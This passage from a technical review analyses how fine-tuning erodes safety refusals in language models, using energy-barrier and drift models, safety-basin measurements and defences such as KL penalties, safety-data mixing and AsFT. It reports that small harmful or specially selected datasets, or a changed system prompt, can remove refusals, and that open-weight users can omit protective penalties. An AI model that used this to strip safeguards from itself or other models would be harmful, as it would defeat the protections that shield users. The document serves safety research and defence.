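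In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues compared the scores that a model's layers gave to typical opening words of refusals and of compliant answers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the late layers, but the compliance score ended up higher. A model that mostly picks the higher-scoring word will switch abruptly from refusing to complying when the compliance score overtakes the refusal score, even if the scores change gradually.

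We can at least use the edge to predict how far the weights may move. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in the weights. A small weight change δ damages alignment by approximately ½ δᵀFδ. The changes that keep this damage below a given limit form an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions on which refusals depend and wide in the rest. If the model is drifting, we can calculate the time to failure by dividing its distance to the edge by its speed. To estimate that time for a model behind an energy barrier, we also need to know the height of the barrier and the strength of the noise.

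### What keeps the old valley in place

The tilted double well favours the metastability account because it keeps the old loss and adds the new objective to it. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the loss on the new data alone. The terms x⁴/4 − x²/2 disappear along with the safety data, leaving only the slope −f·x, unless the new loss has its own barrier between refusing and complying.

The old valley may well still exist on the original loss, even though fine-tuning no longer trains on it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, and that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weight space without erasing it. But the valley restrains fine-tuning only if the training objective includes the original loss.

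Restoring a model's safety training seems to be about as easy as undoing it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they needed 50. If both changes took place on one fixed landscape, and the compliant state lay in the deeper valley, restoring safety would take far longer than undoing it. We would expect both to be quick if each dataset creates its own slope.

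A barrier has a better chance if the fine-tuner mixes in safety data. Suppose a share s of the examples comes from the old safety training and the rest exert a push of f = 0.1. The loss is then

s · (x⁴/4 − x²/2) − (1 − s) · 0.1x

There is no barrier when the share is below about 21% of the data. If the temperature stays at 0.02, the barrier multiplies the wait by only 1.4 at a share of 25%, but by about 50 at 50% and 3,500 at 75%. The threshold share rises with the push, from 2.5% at f = 0.01 to 50% at f = 0.385.

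The fine-tuner can also penalise the model for departing from its old behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested both approaches against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Their penalised loss is

L = L(new data) + λ · KL(new model, old model)

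λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' answer probabilities are. The penalty and its slope are both zero at the old weights, so the penalty does not resist the first step. It then grows roughly with the square of the distance from the old weights. If its curvature is k, it stops a push of strength f at a distance of f/k.

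Penalizing divergence from the old model creates a new minimum near it, but not necessarily a barrier. If the penalty keeps growing faster than the new data's loss falls, there is no lower minimum further out, and the model is stable rather than metastable. If the penalty levels off, there can be a lower minimum beyond a barrier, in which case escape theory applies. Kaczér and colleagues compute the divergence on the fine-tuning data, so the penalty directly limits changes to the model's answers to those prompts. It protects refusals of other prompts only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as those answers.

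In their tests, the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment quite effectively, but it also hindered learning of an artificial arithmetic task that required very different behaviour. Mixing in randomly chosen harmless examples, at shares from 1% to 50%, had a mediocre effect on misalignment and made the answers less coherent. The best overall method selected examples to which an aligned model assigned high probability and deliberately misaligned models assigned low probability. These examples raise the loss at the misaligned state more than randomly chosen ones do.

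Kaczér and colleagues also cite an experiment in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. The theory predicts this, because the penalty is part of the objective and disappears when the objective is replaced. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can require the penalty, but someone who downloads a model's weights writes the whole objective and can leave it out. Open-weight models therefore need a barrier in the loss on the attacker's own data.

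### How harmless data can bend towards harm

Training on harmful examples clearly pushes against refusals, but it is less clear why training on maths problems should. If refusals depend on 100 directions out of 7 billion, a step in a random direction has, on average, only one part in 70 million of its squared length along them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues propose an explanation that requires neither noise nor a barrier. It depends on three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition.

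The first condition is low-rank sensitivity, meaning that refusals depend almost entirely on a few directions. Springer and colleagues find these directions with the Fisher matrix and write λ for the smallest curvature among them. The second condition, initial orthogonality, is that the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in these directions, so the first steps barely change the refusals.

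The last condition is curvature coupling. As the weights move, the gradient turns. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, H·g may not, and γ measures how much of it lies in them.

For example, suppose one weight, a, helps with maths, another, s, controls refusals, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − c·a·s. At a = s = 0, the loss slopes only along a. Once a has grown, the loss also falls as s grows, at a rate of c·a. So a grows as t and s grows as ct²/2. If moving s damages refusals by ½λs², the damage at time t is λc²t⁴/8.

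In the general case, Springer and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage of order λγ²t⁴ during an early stretch of training. If the damage grows as t⁴ throughout a run, it is about 1% of its final value a third of the way through and about 6% halfway through. If the gradient has a substantial sensitive component from the start, as one would expect with harmful data, the damage grows as t² instead.

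The theorem is about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely short steps and no noise, so it does not involve batch size or temperature. It describes drift, and the collapses that look sudden are smooth curves that start out very flat.

The proof has a gap. It gets the t⁴ term by squaring the movement in the sensitive directions, but it also subtracts an error that grows as t³. At small t this error can be larger than the t⁴ term, and then the bound doesn't guarantee any damage. A tighter proof may be possible, because the t³ error vanishes if the gradient at the start has exactly no effect on the refusals, but the condition only requires the effect to be close to zero. The proof also gives γ²t⁴ without the extra λ, because the formal definition of γ already includes the curvature.

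A more serious problem is the assumption that the starting model is optimal, meaning that its answer probabilities exactly match the ideal ones. Guo and colleagues measured attack success rates of 6.2% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 7.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct before any further training. If a model is not at a minimum of its safety loss, the loss has a slope, and fine-tuning can raise or lower the loss in proportion to t. Early in training, a change proportional to t outweighs one proportional to t⁴.

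In an appendix, Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption, that every small change in the weights raises the safety loss by at least the quadratic amount, minus a cubic error. This doesn't help much, because the model still has to start at a minimum of its safety loss. If the loss had any slope there, a small step down it would improve the refusals and break the assumption.

Their experiments test only part of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average grades when training updated all the weights.

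| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

With full fine-tuning, every dataset made both models more harmful. The same was mostly true with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, but Llama's grade after training on summaries or maths was 1.10, no worse than before.

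Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate the Fisher matrix. They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far each run had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When training updated all the weights, the score separated the harmless datasets from the damaging ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. For LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the damage. The score uses the final change in the weights, so it can be calculated only after fine-tuning, and it would be high whether the weights moved straight into the sensitive directions or curved into them. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, check that the gradient starts out orthogonal, or test whether the damage grows as t⁴.

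Other work casts doubt on the orthogonal start. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) compares how a model's internal activations change during harmless fine-tuning with a direction that points back towards its behaviour before alignment. The cosine between the two is 1 if the activations move exactly along that direction and 0 if they move at right angles to it. It was 0.43 after the first update and reached 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction cut harmfulness from 19% to 8.5%. The result doesn't refute the orthogonal-start condition, because it concerns activations and not weights, but it suggests that fine-tuning moves the model towards its earlier behaviour from the first update rather than gradually turning that way.

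The experiments with selected data also suggest that the initial push matters. Guo and colleagues took a Llama 3.1 model that had received extra safety training on 256 examples and fine-tuned it on Alpaca data. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 83%, while using the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data raised it to 54%. The weaker push did less damage, but most of the damage remained. Curvature coupling could explain the remaining damage, as could a push that the selection failed to remove.

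Guo and colleagues' measurements of curvature are harder to reconcile with the theory. Extra safety training made the sensitive directions about 100 times flatter across most of the network, which should make λ small and the damage slow. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the curvature in one part of the last layer by a factor of 11. The sensitivity therefore changes a great deal during the run, but Springer and colleagues allow for change only if its effect is smaller than that of γ. The flattening may be partly an artefact, because Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from squared gradients on examples from the safety training set, and those gradients shrink as a model learns to fit the examples.

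Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain the side effects of fine-tuning without requiring an orthogonal start. For a least-squares loss, they prove a lower bound on the side effects that depends on the overlap between the directions the new examples can change and the directions that matter for other behaviour. Their result also involves no barrier.

Springer and colleagues called degradation "structurally inevitable" under the instability theory's three conditions. A follow-up by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same people, made softer claims. Its June abstract, which carried the title of an unrelated paper on adversarial prompts, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, describes the conditions as sufficient for degradation and concludes that protection based on the initial gradient "can fail". The abstract keeps the quartic onset and presents the Fisher matrix as a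 proxy for the degree of damage. It doesn't mention any measurement of γ, so it adds little independent support.

### Telling escape from drift

Experiments can distinguish escape from drift without locating the pass over the barrier. At f = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, with plain SGD and uniform noise, halving the learning rate multiplies the number of steps before escape by about 120. Doubling the batch size multiplies it by about 60 and hardly affects drift, but the batch-size test is fair only if the learning rate stays fixed and time is measured in steps rather than epochs.

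With full-batch training, a barrier should hold indefinitely unless the learning rate is high enough to throw the weights out of the valley.

The loss is a less reliable sign of a barrier crossing than it seems. It must rise before a run can cross, but uniform noise already keeps it above the valley floor by about ε/2 for each direction in which the noise acts. With 1,000 such directions and ε = 0.02, the average excess is 10 and its random variation is about 0.45, enough to hide a barrier of 0.25. It is safer to save the weights at intervals and continue training from each set without noise. Weights that have not yet crossed a pass will return to a state in which the model refuses.

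There is some evidence that general abilities decline in a drift-like way. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that runs under fixed training conditions follow one shared curve as they learn a narrow task and lose broader skills, and that many stabilising methods mainly change how fast a run moves along it. Activated escapes would vary much more between runs, at least in their timing. Refusals might behave differently, so they need separate tests.

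| Test | Activated escape | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | Many times more steps before collapse | About twice as many steps |
| Double the batch size | Many times more steps | Almost no change |
| Train on the full batch | Refusals last indefinitely | Collapse at about the same step |
| Repeat with other random seeds | Collapse times vary about as much as their average | Collapse times lie close together |
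| Track the loss on all the fine-tuning data | Rises before the collapse, though noise may hide it | Falls throughout |
| Continue without noise from weights saved before the collapse | Model settles back into refusing | Collapse goes ahead |
| Keep more safety data in the mix | Wait grows roughly exponentially | Modest delay, until there is enough to create a minimum |

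## Small networks in which escape times were measured

Measuring a mean escape time takes many repeated runs, so researchers have done it in very small networks. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trapped a network with 170 parameters and measured how long it took to escape.

The network has three layers of weights and only multiplies and adds, so the whole of it amounts to one matrix. Its training data contain a strong feature and a weak one. L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, creates the trap. To express a feature, the network needs weights for it in all three layers, and the effect is the product of the three. If all three are small, their product is tiny, but the penalty grows only with their squares, so a network starting to learn the feature pays more in penalty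 than it gains in accuracy. For each feature, the loss is

½(λ − s)² + (3β/2) · λ^(2/3)

where λ is how strongly the network expresses the feature, s is the feature's strength in the data and β is the strength of the penalty. Near λ = 0 the second term rises steeply, which makes a barrier. A network with only two layers has no such barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner first trained the network with a penalty just strong enough (β = 0.361) to make it drop the weak feature. They then lowered β to 0.32, where a network starting from random weights learns both features, and continued training. A stronger initial penalty made the network drop both features.

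| Starting point | Epochs until the network had learned both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 |
| Strong feature only | About 5,500 |
| Neither feature | More than 10,000 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, which takes eight steps here, so 5,500 epochs are 44,000 steps. The networks that started with neither feature escaped in two stages, spending more than 7,000 epochs in the first trap before entering the second.

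### Does the wait follow Arrhenius' law?

To test whether noise caused the escapes, Ersoy and Wiesner repeated the experiment at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. Arrhenius' law predicts that the logarithm of the mean escape time rises linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. A straight line fitted the five points with R² = 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit).

A high R² is easy to get with five points, so it needs to be compared with the R² that other laws would give. If the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, as it is for drift, the same plot would give an R² of about 0.91. Any other power of the learning rate would give the same value, including the powers that the heavy-tailed theories predict. If the escape times are exponentially distributed, a mean of 50 runs is uncertain by about 14%, which is unlikely to explain the difference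 in R². The exponential law therefore fits better than plain drift.

Ersoy and Wiesner left out some obvious checks. They kept the batch size at 64 throughout the sweep, so they didn't test the batch-size half of the rule that temperature equals learning rate over batch size. They mention that escape times varied between runs but don't compare the spread with the mean. They also don't report a run with all 512 examples in every batch. If mini-batch noise causes escape, the network should never escape in such a run.

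### A fifty-fold gap

The slope of the fitted line gives an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. But Ersoy and Wiesner calculate that the loss on the lowest path out of the trap rises by only about 0.003, a fiftieth as much. They attribute the gap to the network's other 169 directions. In their account, the trap is sharply curved in most of these directions and the pass is much flatter, and they count this difference as part of the barrier:

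effective barrier = ΔE − (T/2) · Σ ln(curvature at pass / curvature at trap)

This explanation doesn't work. In the Kramers formula, a broad pass shortens the escape time, so the extra term should have the opposite sign and lower the effective barrier. The term also can't affect the figure of 0.15, which comes from the slope of the line. The term is proportional to the temperature T, and Arrhenius' law divides the barrier by T, so the term becomes a constant that shifts the line without changing its slope.

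Part of the gap may come from an error in the smaller number. Solving the paper's equations at β = 0.32 puts the pass at λ = 0.09, not at 0.41 as Ersoy and Wiesner have it, and gives a barrier of 0.028. That would reduce the gap to about fivefold. However, under the same equations, the state with both features has a loss about 0.02 higher than the trap's, so it is odd that the network left the trap for that state. The simulation may have used different settings from those in the text, since one caption gives β as 0.03.

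The larger number is probably too high. A lower learning rate makes every movement take more steps, with or without a barrier, and the fit doesn't correct for this. If the mean escape times in the sweep spanned a factor of 100, this effect alone would produce nearly half of the slope. The temperature scale is also doubtful because Ersoy and Wiesner estimated it from the total gradient noise in all directions. If they used that total for the noise along the escape route, both the temperature and the barrier came out too high.

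It is also unclear how noise could start the escape. The gradient for a weight in one layer is multiplied by the weights in the other two. At the bottom of the trap, the weak feature's weights are zero in every layer, so their gradients are zero on every mini-batch. Ersoy and Wiesner cite a 2023 paper by Wang and Jacot on "one-way jumps from high to low rank", which means losing features, but Ersoy and Wiesner's network gained one. The networks that escaped must have had weights for the weak feature that were not exactly zero, or some other source of randomness.

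The sweep is still the most direct evidence that noise can free a trained network from a trap. It shows how the escape time depends on the learning rate, but we can't use it to check whether a barrier of known height produces the predicted escape time.

### Difference or ratio?

The sweep also can't show whether the escape time depends on the difference between the losses at the saddle and the minimum or on their ratio. It changed the learning rate but not the barrier, so both laws predict a straight line on the Arrhenius plot. An experiment would have to vary the barrier height to distinguish them.

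Mori and colleagues measured escape times to test their ratio law, although their networks had no known barrier to cross. They chose a threshold loss and counted the steps training took to first exceed it, averaging over 100 runs for each threshold. Their first test was linear regression, where the loss surface is a simple bowl. With one example per batch, a learning rate of 0.1 and a single weight, the law predicts that doubling the threshold multiplies the escape time by about 1,400. The measured times followed the predicted power law, including its dependence on the number of weights.

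Their second test used a network with ten hidden units that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it until the loss settled at about 0.035, then continued with ten examples per batch at several learning rates. The time to reach a threshold again grew as a power of the ratio between the threshold and the starting loss. The predicted power depends on the largest curvature, which they estimated at 95.6, and on the number of clearly curved directions. They could only estimate that number as roughly ten and chose nine because it matched the data, so the prediction agrees with the measurements partly because it was fitted to them.

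These experiments show that noise can push a trained network to a higher loss, and that the time this takes grows steeply with the size of the increase. They don't show what happens when the network reaches a pass between two valleys of the loss. For uniform noise, mathematicians have proved that the time to reach the height of the pass and the time to escape grow at the same exponential rate, but Mori and colleagues have to assume something similar for noise that varies with the loss.

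They also measured the noise directly in larger image classifiers, where it was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on. A safety-trained model has a high loss on harmful answers when fine-tuning starts, which makes it more like a network early in training, so the ratio law may not apply to the first steps of harmful fine-tuning.

### Penalties that protect old knowledge

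If barriers keep a network in its current state, raising them should protect what it has learned but make new learning harder. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (Kim, 2026) applies Kramers' theory to this trade-off in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. A common method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Kim treats the penalty as an energy barrier that grows by the same amount with each task, so each task reduces the rate of escape to a new state by the same factor. With Kim's numbers, each task adds 0.05 to a barrier of 1 at a temperature of 0.22, so ten more tasks make escape about ten times slower.

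The evidence for this is a simulation of a single particle in a double well, with no neural network. Kim also imposed the barrier's growth by scaling up the whole landscape, so the simulation confirms Kramers' formula but doesn't test whether the penalty produces a growing barrier. The simulated barrier grows by 0.10 per task, twice as fast as in the formula.

An appendix to the paper treats the penalty more carefully. It acknowledges that a bowl-shaped penalty creates no barrier by itself and can only raise one that the landscape already has. Kim therefore adds it to a double well:

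(x² − 1)² + (k/2) · (x + 1)²

Here x = −1 is the old state and k is the accumulated strength of the penalty. For small k the barrier grows steadily, as Kim assumes. But the new state also rises, and its valley disappears at k = 1. By then the barrier has grown only from 1 to about 1.7. Beyond that point the network can't settle into the new state, however long it runs. Strong penalties of this kind therefore stop new learning altogether rather than making it exponentially slow.

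As a remedy, Kim proposes raising the temperature in step with the barrier or adding short bursts of noise. In the simulation, bursts at a temperature of 0.95 produced frequent crossings, while a steady temperature of 0.22 produced none.

Kim predicts that the number of training steps needed to learn a new task will grow exponentially with the number of earlier tasks. Kim proposes testing this on standard continual-learning benchmarks but doesn't report doing so.

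### Does delayed generalisation involve a barrier?

Ersoy and Wiesner designed their trap to explain grokking. Early in training, a network that groks gets nearly all its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Much later, after a long plateau in which little seems to happen, it abruptly starts to get the new ones right too. The plateau and sudden change look like an escape from a metastable state, but researchers disagree about whether there is a barrier.

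In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue that grokking resembles water vapour condensing. They calculated which states a two-layer network occupies once noisy training has reached equilibrium. As they changed the amount of data, the noise or the network's width, a new minimum appeared and eventually became as favourable as the old one. At that point some neurons had learned the useful feature while others had not, like droplets in a vapour. Simulations with 200 networks agreed well with the theory up to the transition.

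The calculation describes equilibrium, so it doesn't give the time a network takes to get from one minimum to the other. It also replaces the training examples with a continuous average, which removes the gap between training and test performance. Rubin and colleagues say this leaves out the generalisation side of grokking and keeps only the underlying feature learning.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for a barrier between memorising and generalising. They trained one-layer transformers, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on arithmetic modulo 67, and estimated how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. A barrier would appear as a rise in loss or a shrinking volume of weight space between the two, but they found neither. They conclude that the memorising network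 isn't metastable, and compare it to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast to crystallise and now rearranges itself very slowly.

That does not quite refute Rubin and colleagues, who studied different networks and data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The argument also has a gap, because their map has only two coordinates while the networks have far more weights. The map would not show a ridge between two settings of the weights that have the same loss and accuracy.

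In a metastable state, the chance of escape in the next step doesn't depend on how long the run has already been there, whereas glass rearranges more and more slowly as it ages. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports this kind of slowdown during memorisation, which supports the glass account. A third explanation, which requires neither glass nor a barrier, is that weight decay can slowly shrink the weights along the floor of a valley until the network reaches a solution that generalises.

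Ersoy and Wiesner's grokking experiment looks more like drift than escape. They trained a trapped network on 25 examples, and the test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs before it suddenly fell. But the batch size was 64, so unless the software repeated examples, every batch contained all 25 and there was no mini-batch noise. The penalty was also very weak (β = 0.0025), which leaves almost no barrier. If each layer had kept a weight of only about 0.01 for the weak feature, plain gradient descent would have needed roughly 1,500 steps to make it grow, because multiplying three small weights together makes growth slow at first.

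### From 170 parameters to billions

In a large language model, the minimum that traps the model might disappear when the training data change. Ersoy and Wiesner changed the objective when they lowered β, but the old state remained a minimum. In their network it would have remained one with new data too, because the data produce no gradient on a feature whose weights are zero in all three layers. Harmful examples produce a large gradient on a safety-trained model from the first step. A closer test would be to train a small network to refuse, switch it to data that reward compliance, and check whether it stays in its original state when every batch contains all the data.

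The trapped network took about 44,000 steps to escape at a learning rate of 0.08, while Llama 2 lost many of its refusals in five steps without any mini-batch noise.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found Arrhenius' law in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, but for escapes that happen while the model generates text with fixed weights, not while it trains. When such a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, the chance that it breaks out depends exponentially on the gap between the scores of the repeated word and the highest-scoring alternative, divided by the sampling temperature. This follows almost directly from how the software picks words at random.

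## The shape of the weight space around safety-trained models

Timing hundreds of escapes is practical for a network with 170 parameters but not for one with 7 billion. For large models, researchers have instead mapped the region around the safety-trained weights by moving them a known distance in some direction and testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues discovered the safety basin by mapping four chat models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of the Llama 2 base model. For each model they drew a random direction and scaled it layer by layer, so that a perturbation of α = 0.1 moves each layer's weights by 10% of their length. They then tested the model at regular intervals between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5 on 80 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. They counted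 an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

Close to the original weights, the attack success rate stayed as low as in the original model. Further out, it rose sharply over a short distance. All four models had such a basin of low attack success around their original weights, but the basins differed in width and depth. Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than Llama 2 7B. The pattern also held with a different set of requests and with another language model as the judge.

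The outer parts of these plots are hard to interpret because the phrase test counts gibberish, which contains no refusal, as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues published some of Llama 2's answers at points along one direction. At α = −0.25, the model solved a school maths problem and complied with a request about computer viruses that it had refused at the centre, so it had lost its refusals while still working. At α = 0.25, it still refused but could no longer solve the maths problem. At both ends of the range, it wrote gibberish.

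### A score for the basin

Peng and colleagues condensed each plot into a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] over all sampled α with S(α) < S_max

Here S(α) is the attack success rate at α, and S_max is its highest possible value, 100. The scores are averages over three random directions, with α sampled evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, though another table in the same paper lists Vicuna at 77.4.

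The VISAGE score depends little on the basin's width. Taken literally, the condition S(α) < S_max excludes every point where all attacks succeed, so a basin with vertical walls would score 100 whether it ended at α = 0.05 or α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as roughly an average depth and leave width to future work.

To test whether the score predicts vulnerability, they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna on harmful examples from Qi and colleagues, updating all the weights over five passes through the data. They then measured the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests.

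| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Llama 2's rate after ten examples is well above the 50% that Qi and colleagues found. This is at least partly because Qi's team counted only answers that got the worst grade, while Peng and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase.

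The model with the higher VISAGE score stayed slightly safer throughout, but with only two models, chance alone would give the right order half the time. After ten examples, both models had lost most of their refusals, and the gap between them was 4 percentage points. With 520 requests, the sampling error of that gap is about 2 points, not counting variation between fine-tuning runs.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* contains a counterexample. Qwen2.5 7B started with a VISAGE score of 78.5 and Llama 3.1 8B with 67.7. After the same fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on Qwen and 9.8% on Llama. Qwen was also less safe than Llama when the examples were chosen in two other ways. The study adjusted the range of α for each model, which may have distorted the comparison.

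The score also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. With the same weights, an older version of Mistral 7B Instruct scored 74.1 with its default prompt, 20.8 with no system prompt and 85.7 with Llama 2's. Anyone who downloads a model can choose its system prompt, and so can shrink the basin without any training.

The trained weights are also not always the safest point in the basin. Without a system prompt, Vicuna resisted harmful requests better after a slight random change to its weights than before. This is further reason to doubt that safety training ends at a minimum of the loss, although attack success rate and loss are different measures.

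Peng and colleagues also trained both models for ten passes on a mix of 100 harmful and 100 safe examples. Attack success stayed at 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. This fits the tilted double well, in which a minimum remains on the refusing side when half the data is safety data, unless the push is strong.

They then plotted how Llama 2's weights moved in the two kinds of run. The weights left the basin when the data was all harmful and stayed inside when it was mixed. The plot shows the plane through the original model and the two fine-tuned ones, because the training path barely shows along random directions. That plane always includes both end points, one unsafe and one safe, so the plot adds little to the refusal rates.

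### Wide in random directions, narrow in chosen ones

Training is almost invisible along random directions for the same reason that a wide basin offers little protection. If refusals depend on 100 directions out of 7 billion, as in the earlier example, a random step of length 1 moves the weights along those directions by only about

√(100 / 7,000,000,000) ≈ 0.00012

A random step must therefore be about 8,000 times as long as a well-aimed one to have the same effect on refusals. If the basin ends at α = 0.25 in a random direction, a well-aimed step of 0.003% of the weights' length would reach its edge.

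The 100 directions are only an illustration, but measured distances suggest a similar scale. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5 7B. With noise of standard deviation 0.003, which moves the weights a distance of about 251, the model still gave safe answers to at least 90% of harmful requests. They compared this distance with how far actual training moves the weights.

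| Change to Qwen2.5 7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise that the model tolerates | 251 |
| To the developer's own further fine-tuned version | 152 |
| To the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stays within the basin and so preserves what the model has learned. The table doesn't support that inference. The harmful run also stayed well within the radius, moving about 3,500 times less than the noise, and the base model, which has had no safety training, is only a tenth of the way out. A model can therefore be within a radius measured with random noise and still be unsafe.

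*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning. Random noise moved the weights of Qwen2.5 14B by 404, nearly as far as a targeted edit, which moved them by 443. But the noise only reduced accuracy on the knowledge the edit was meant to remove from 0.583 to 0.562.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction by training the weights to raise the loss as much as possible at a fixed distance. Along that direction, the model had lost every ability they tested by the first step they plotted. Harmful fine-tuning seems to be much more selective, although they describe it as moving in nearly the same direction. Along the direction of a ten-step harmful run, refusals collapsed quickly while maths, coding and general knowledge held up.

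Another of their experiments shows the same selectivity. They computed one gradient from examples of insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, and another from examples of secure code. General knowledge survived about equally far in both directions, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure-code direction.

### What a wider basin could guarantee

A basin in random directions does imply some protection in every direction, including the worst one, and Chen and colleagues calculate how much. Their theorem applies to a model that gets fresh random noise of standard deviation σ in its weights before it is used:

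score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(score before) − distance/σ)

Each score is the average share of safe answers under the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.003 and a score of 0.9 before fine-tuning, the model is guaranteed a score of at least 0.61 if fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.003. The harmful run moved them by 0.071, and at that distance the guaranteed score is practically zero.

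Guaranteeing a score of even 0.5 at that distance would require the model to tolerate noise about 18 times as strong. Qwen2.5 7B already loses all its coding ability at twice the strength. (The paper also gives 0.01 and 0.03 as noise levels for the basin, but only 0.003 fits its other measurements.) The guarantee would also have to hold against an attacker who trains for longer, since each extra step can increase the distance.

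### A narrow corridor

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could move a model's weights in two directions before the model became unsafe. The alignment direction runs from the base model's weights to those of the safety-trained model. The harmful direction is the one in which harmful fine-tuning moves the safety-trained weights.

| Model | Tolerated along alignment direction | Tolerated along harmful direction | Ratio |
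|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a "narrow safety basin". *LoX* (2025) reports something similar for harmless fine-tuning. In a plot that includes the fine-tuning direction, the safety-trained model lies in a narrow valley close to the edge. Extending the safety update past where safety training stopped moves the model to a flatter area, and the same fine-tuning then no longer reaches the edge.

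These measurements fit the basins that Peng and colleagues found, since a region can be long in one direction and short in another. But Yang and colleagues also claim that any movement at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous, which conflicts with those basins. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, yet Peng and colleagues could move the weights a long way in random directions without the model losing its refusals.

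Yang and colleagues support their claim by comparing average cosines with the alignment direction, which were 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. They take the smaller value as a sign that harmful updates are specially related to that direction. Both averages correspond to angles within half a degree of a right angle. Two random directions in 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001, so 0.0085 is far too large to serve as a baseline for chance.

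The AsFT defence penalizes the part of each update that is at right angles to the alignment direction. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, 4.0% of its answers were unsafe with the penalty and 17.6% without it. Accuracy on the new task was the same.

It is less clear that the alignment direction is responsible for the benefit. If it really is a single direction, nearly all of every update is at right angles to it, so penalising movement at right angles is close to penalising any movement of the weights. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their penalty with a plain penalty on the distance the weights move. They did try penalising movement along the alignment direction instead. This didn't help, but it wouldn't be expected to if updates hardly move in that direction.

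### Do other abilities sit in basins?

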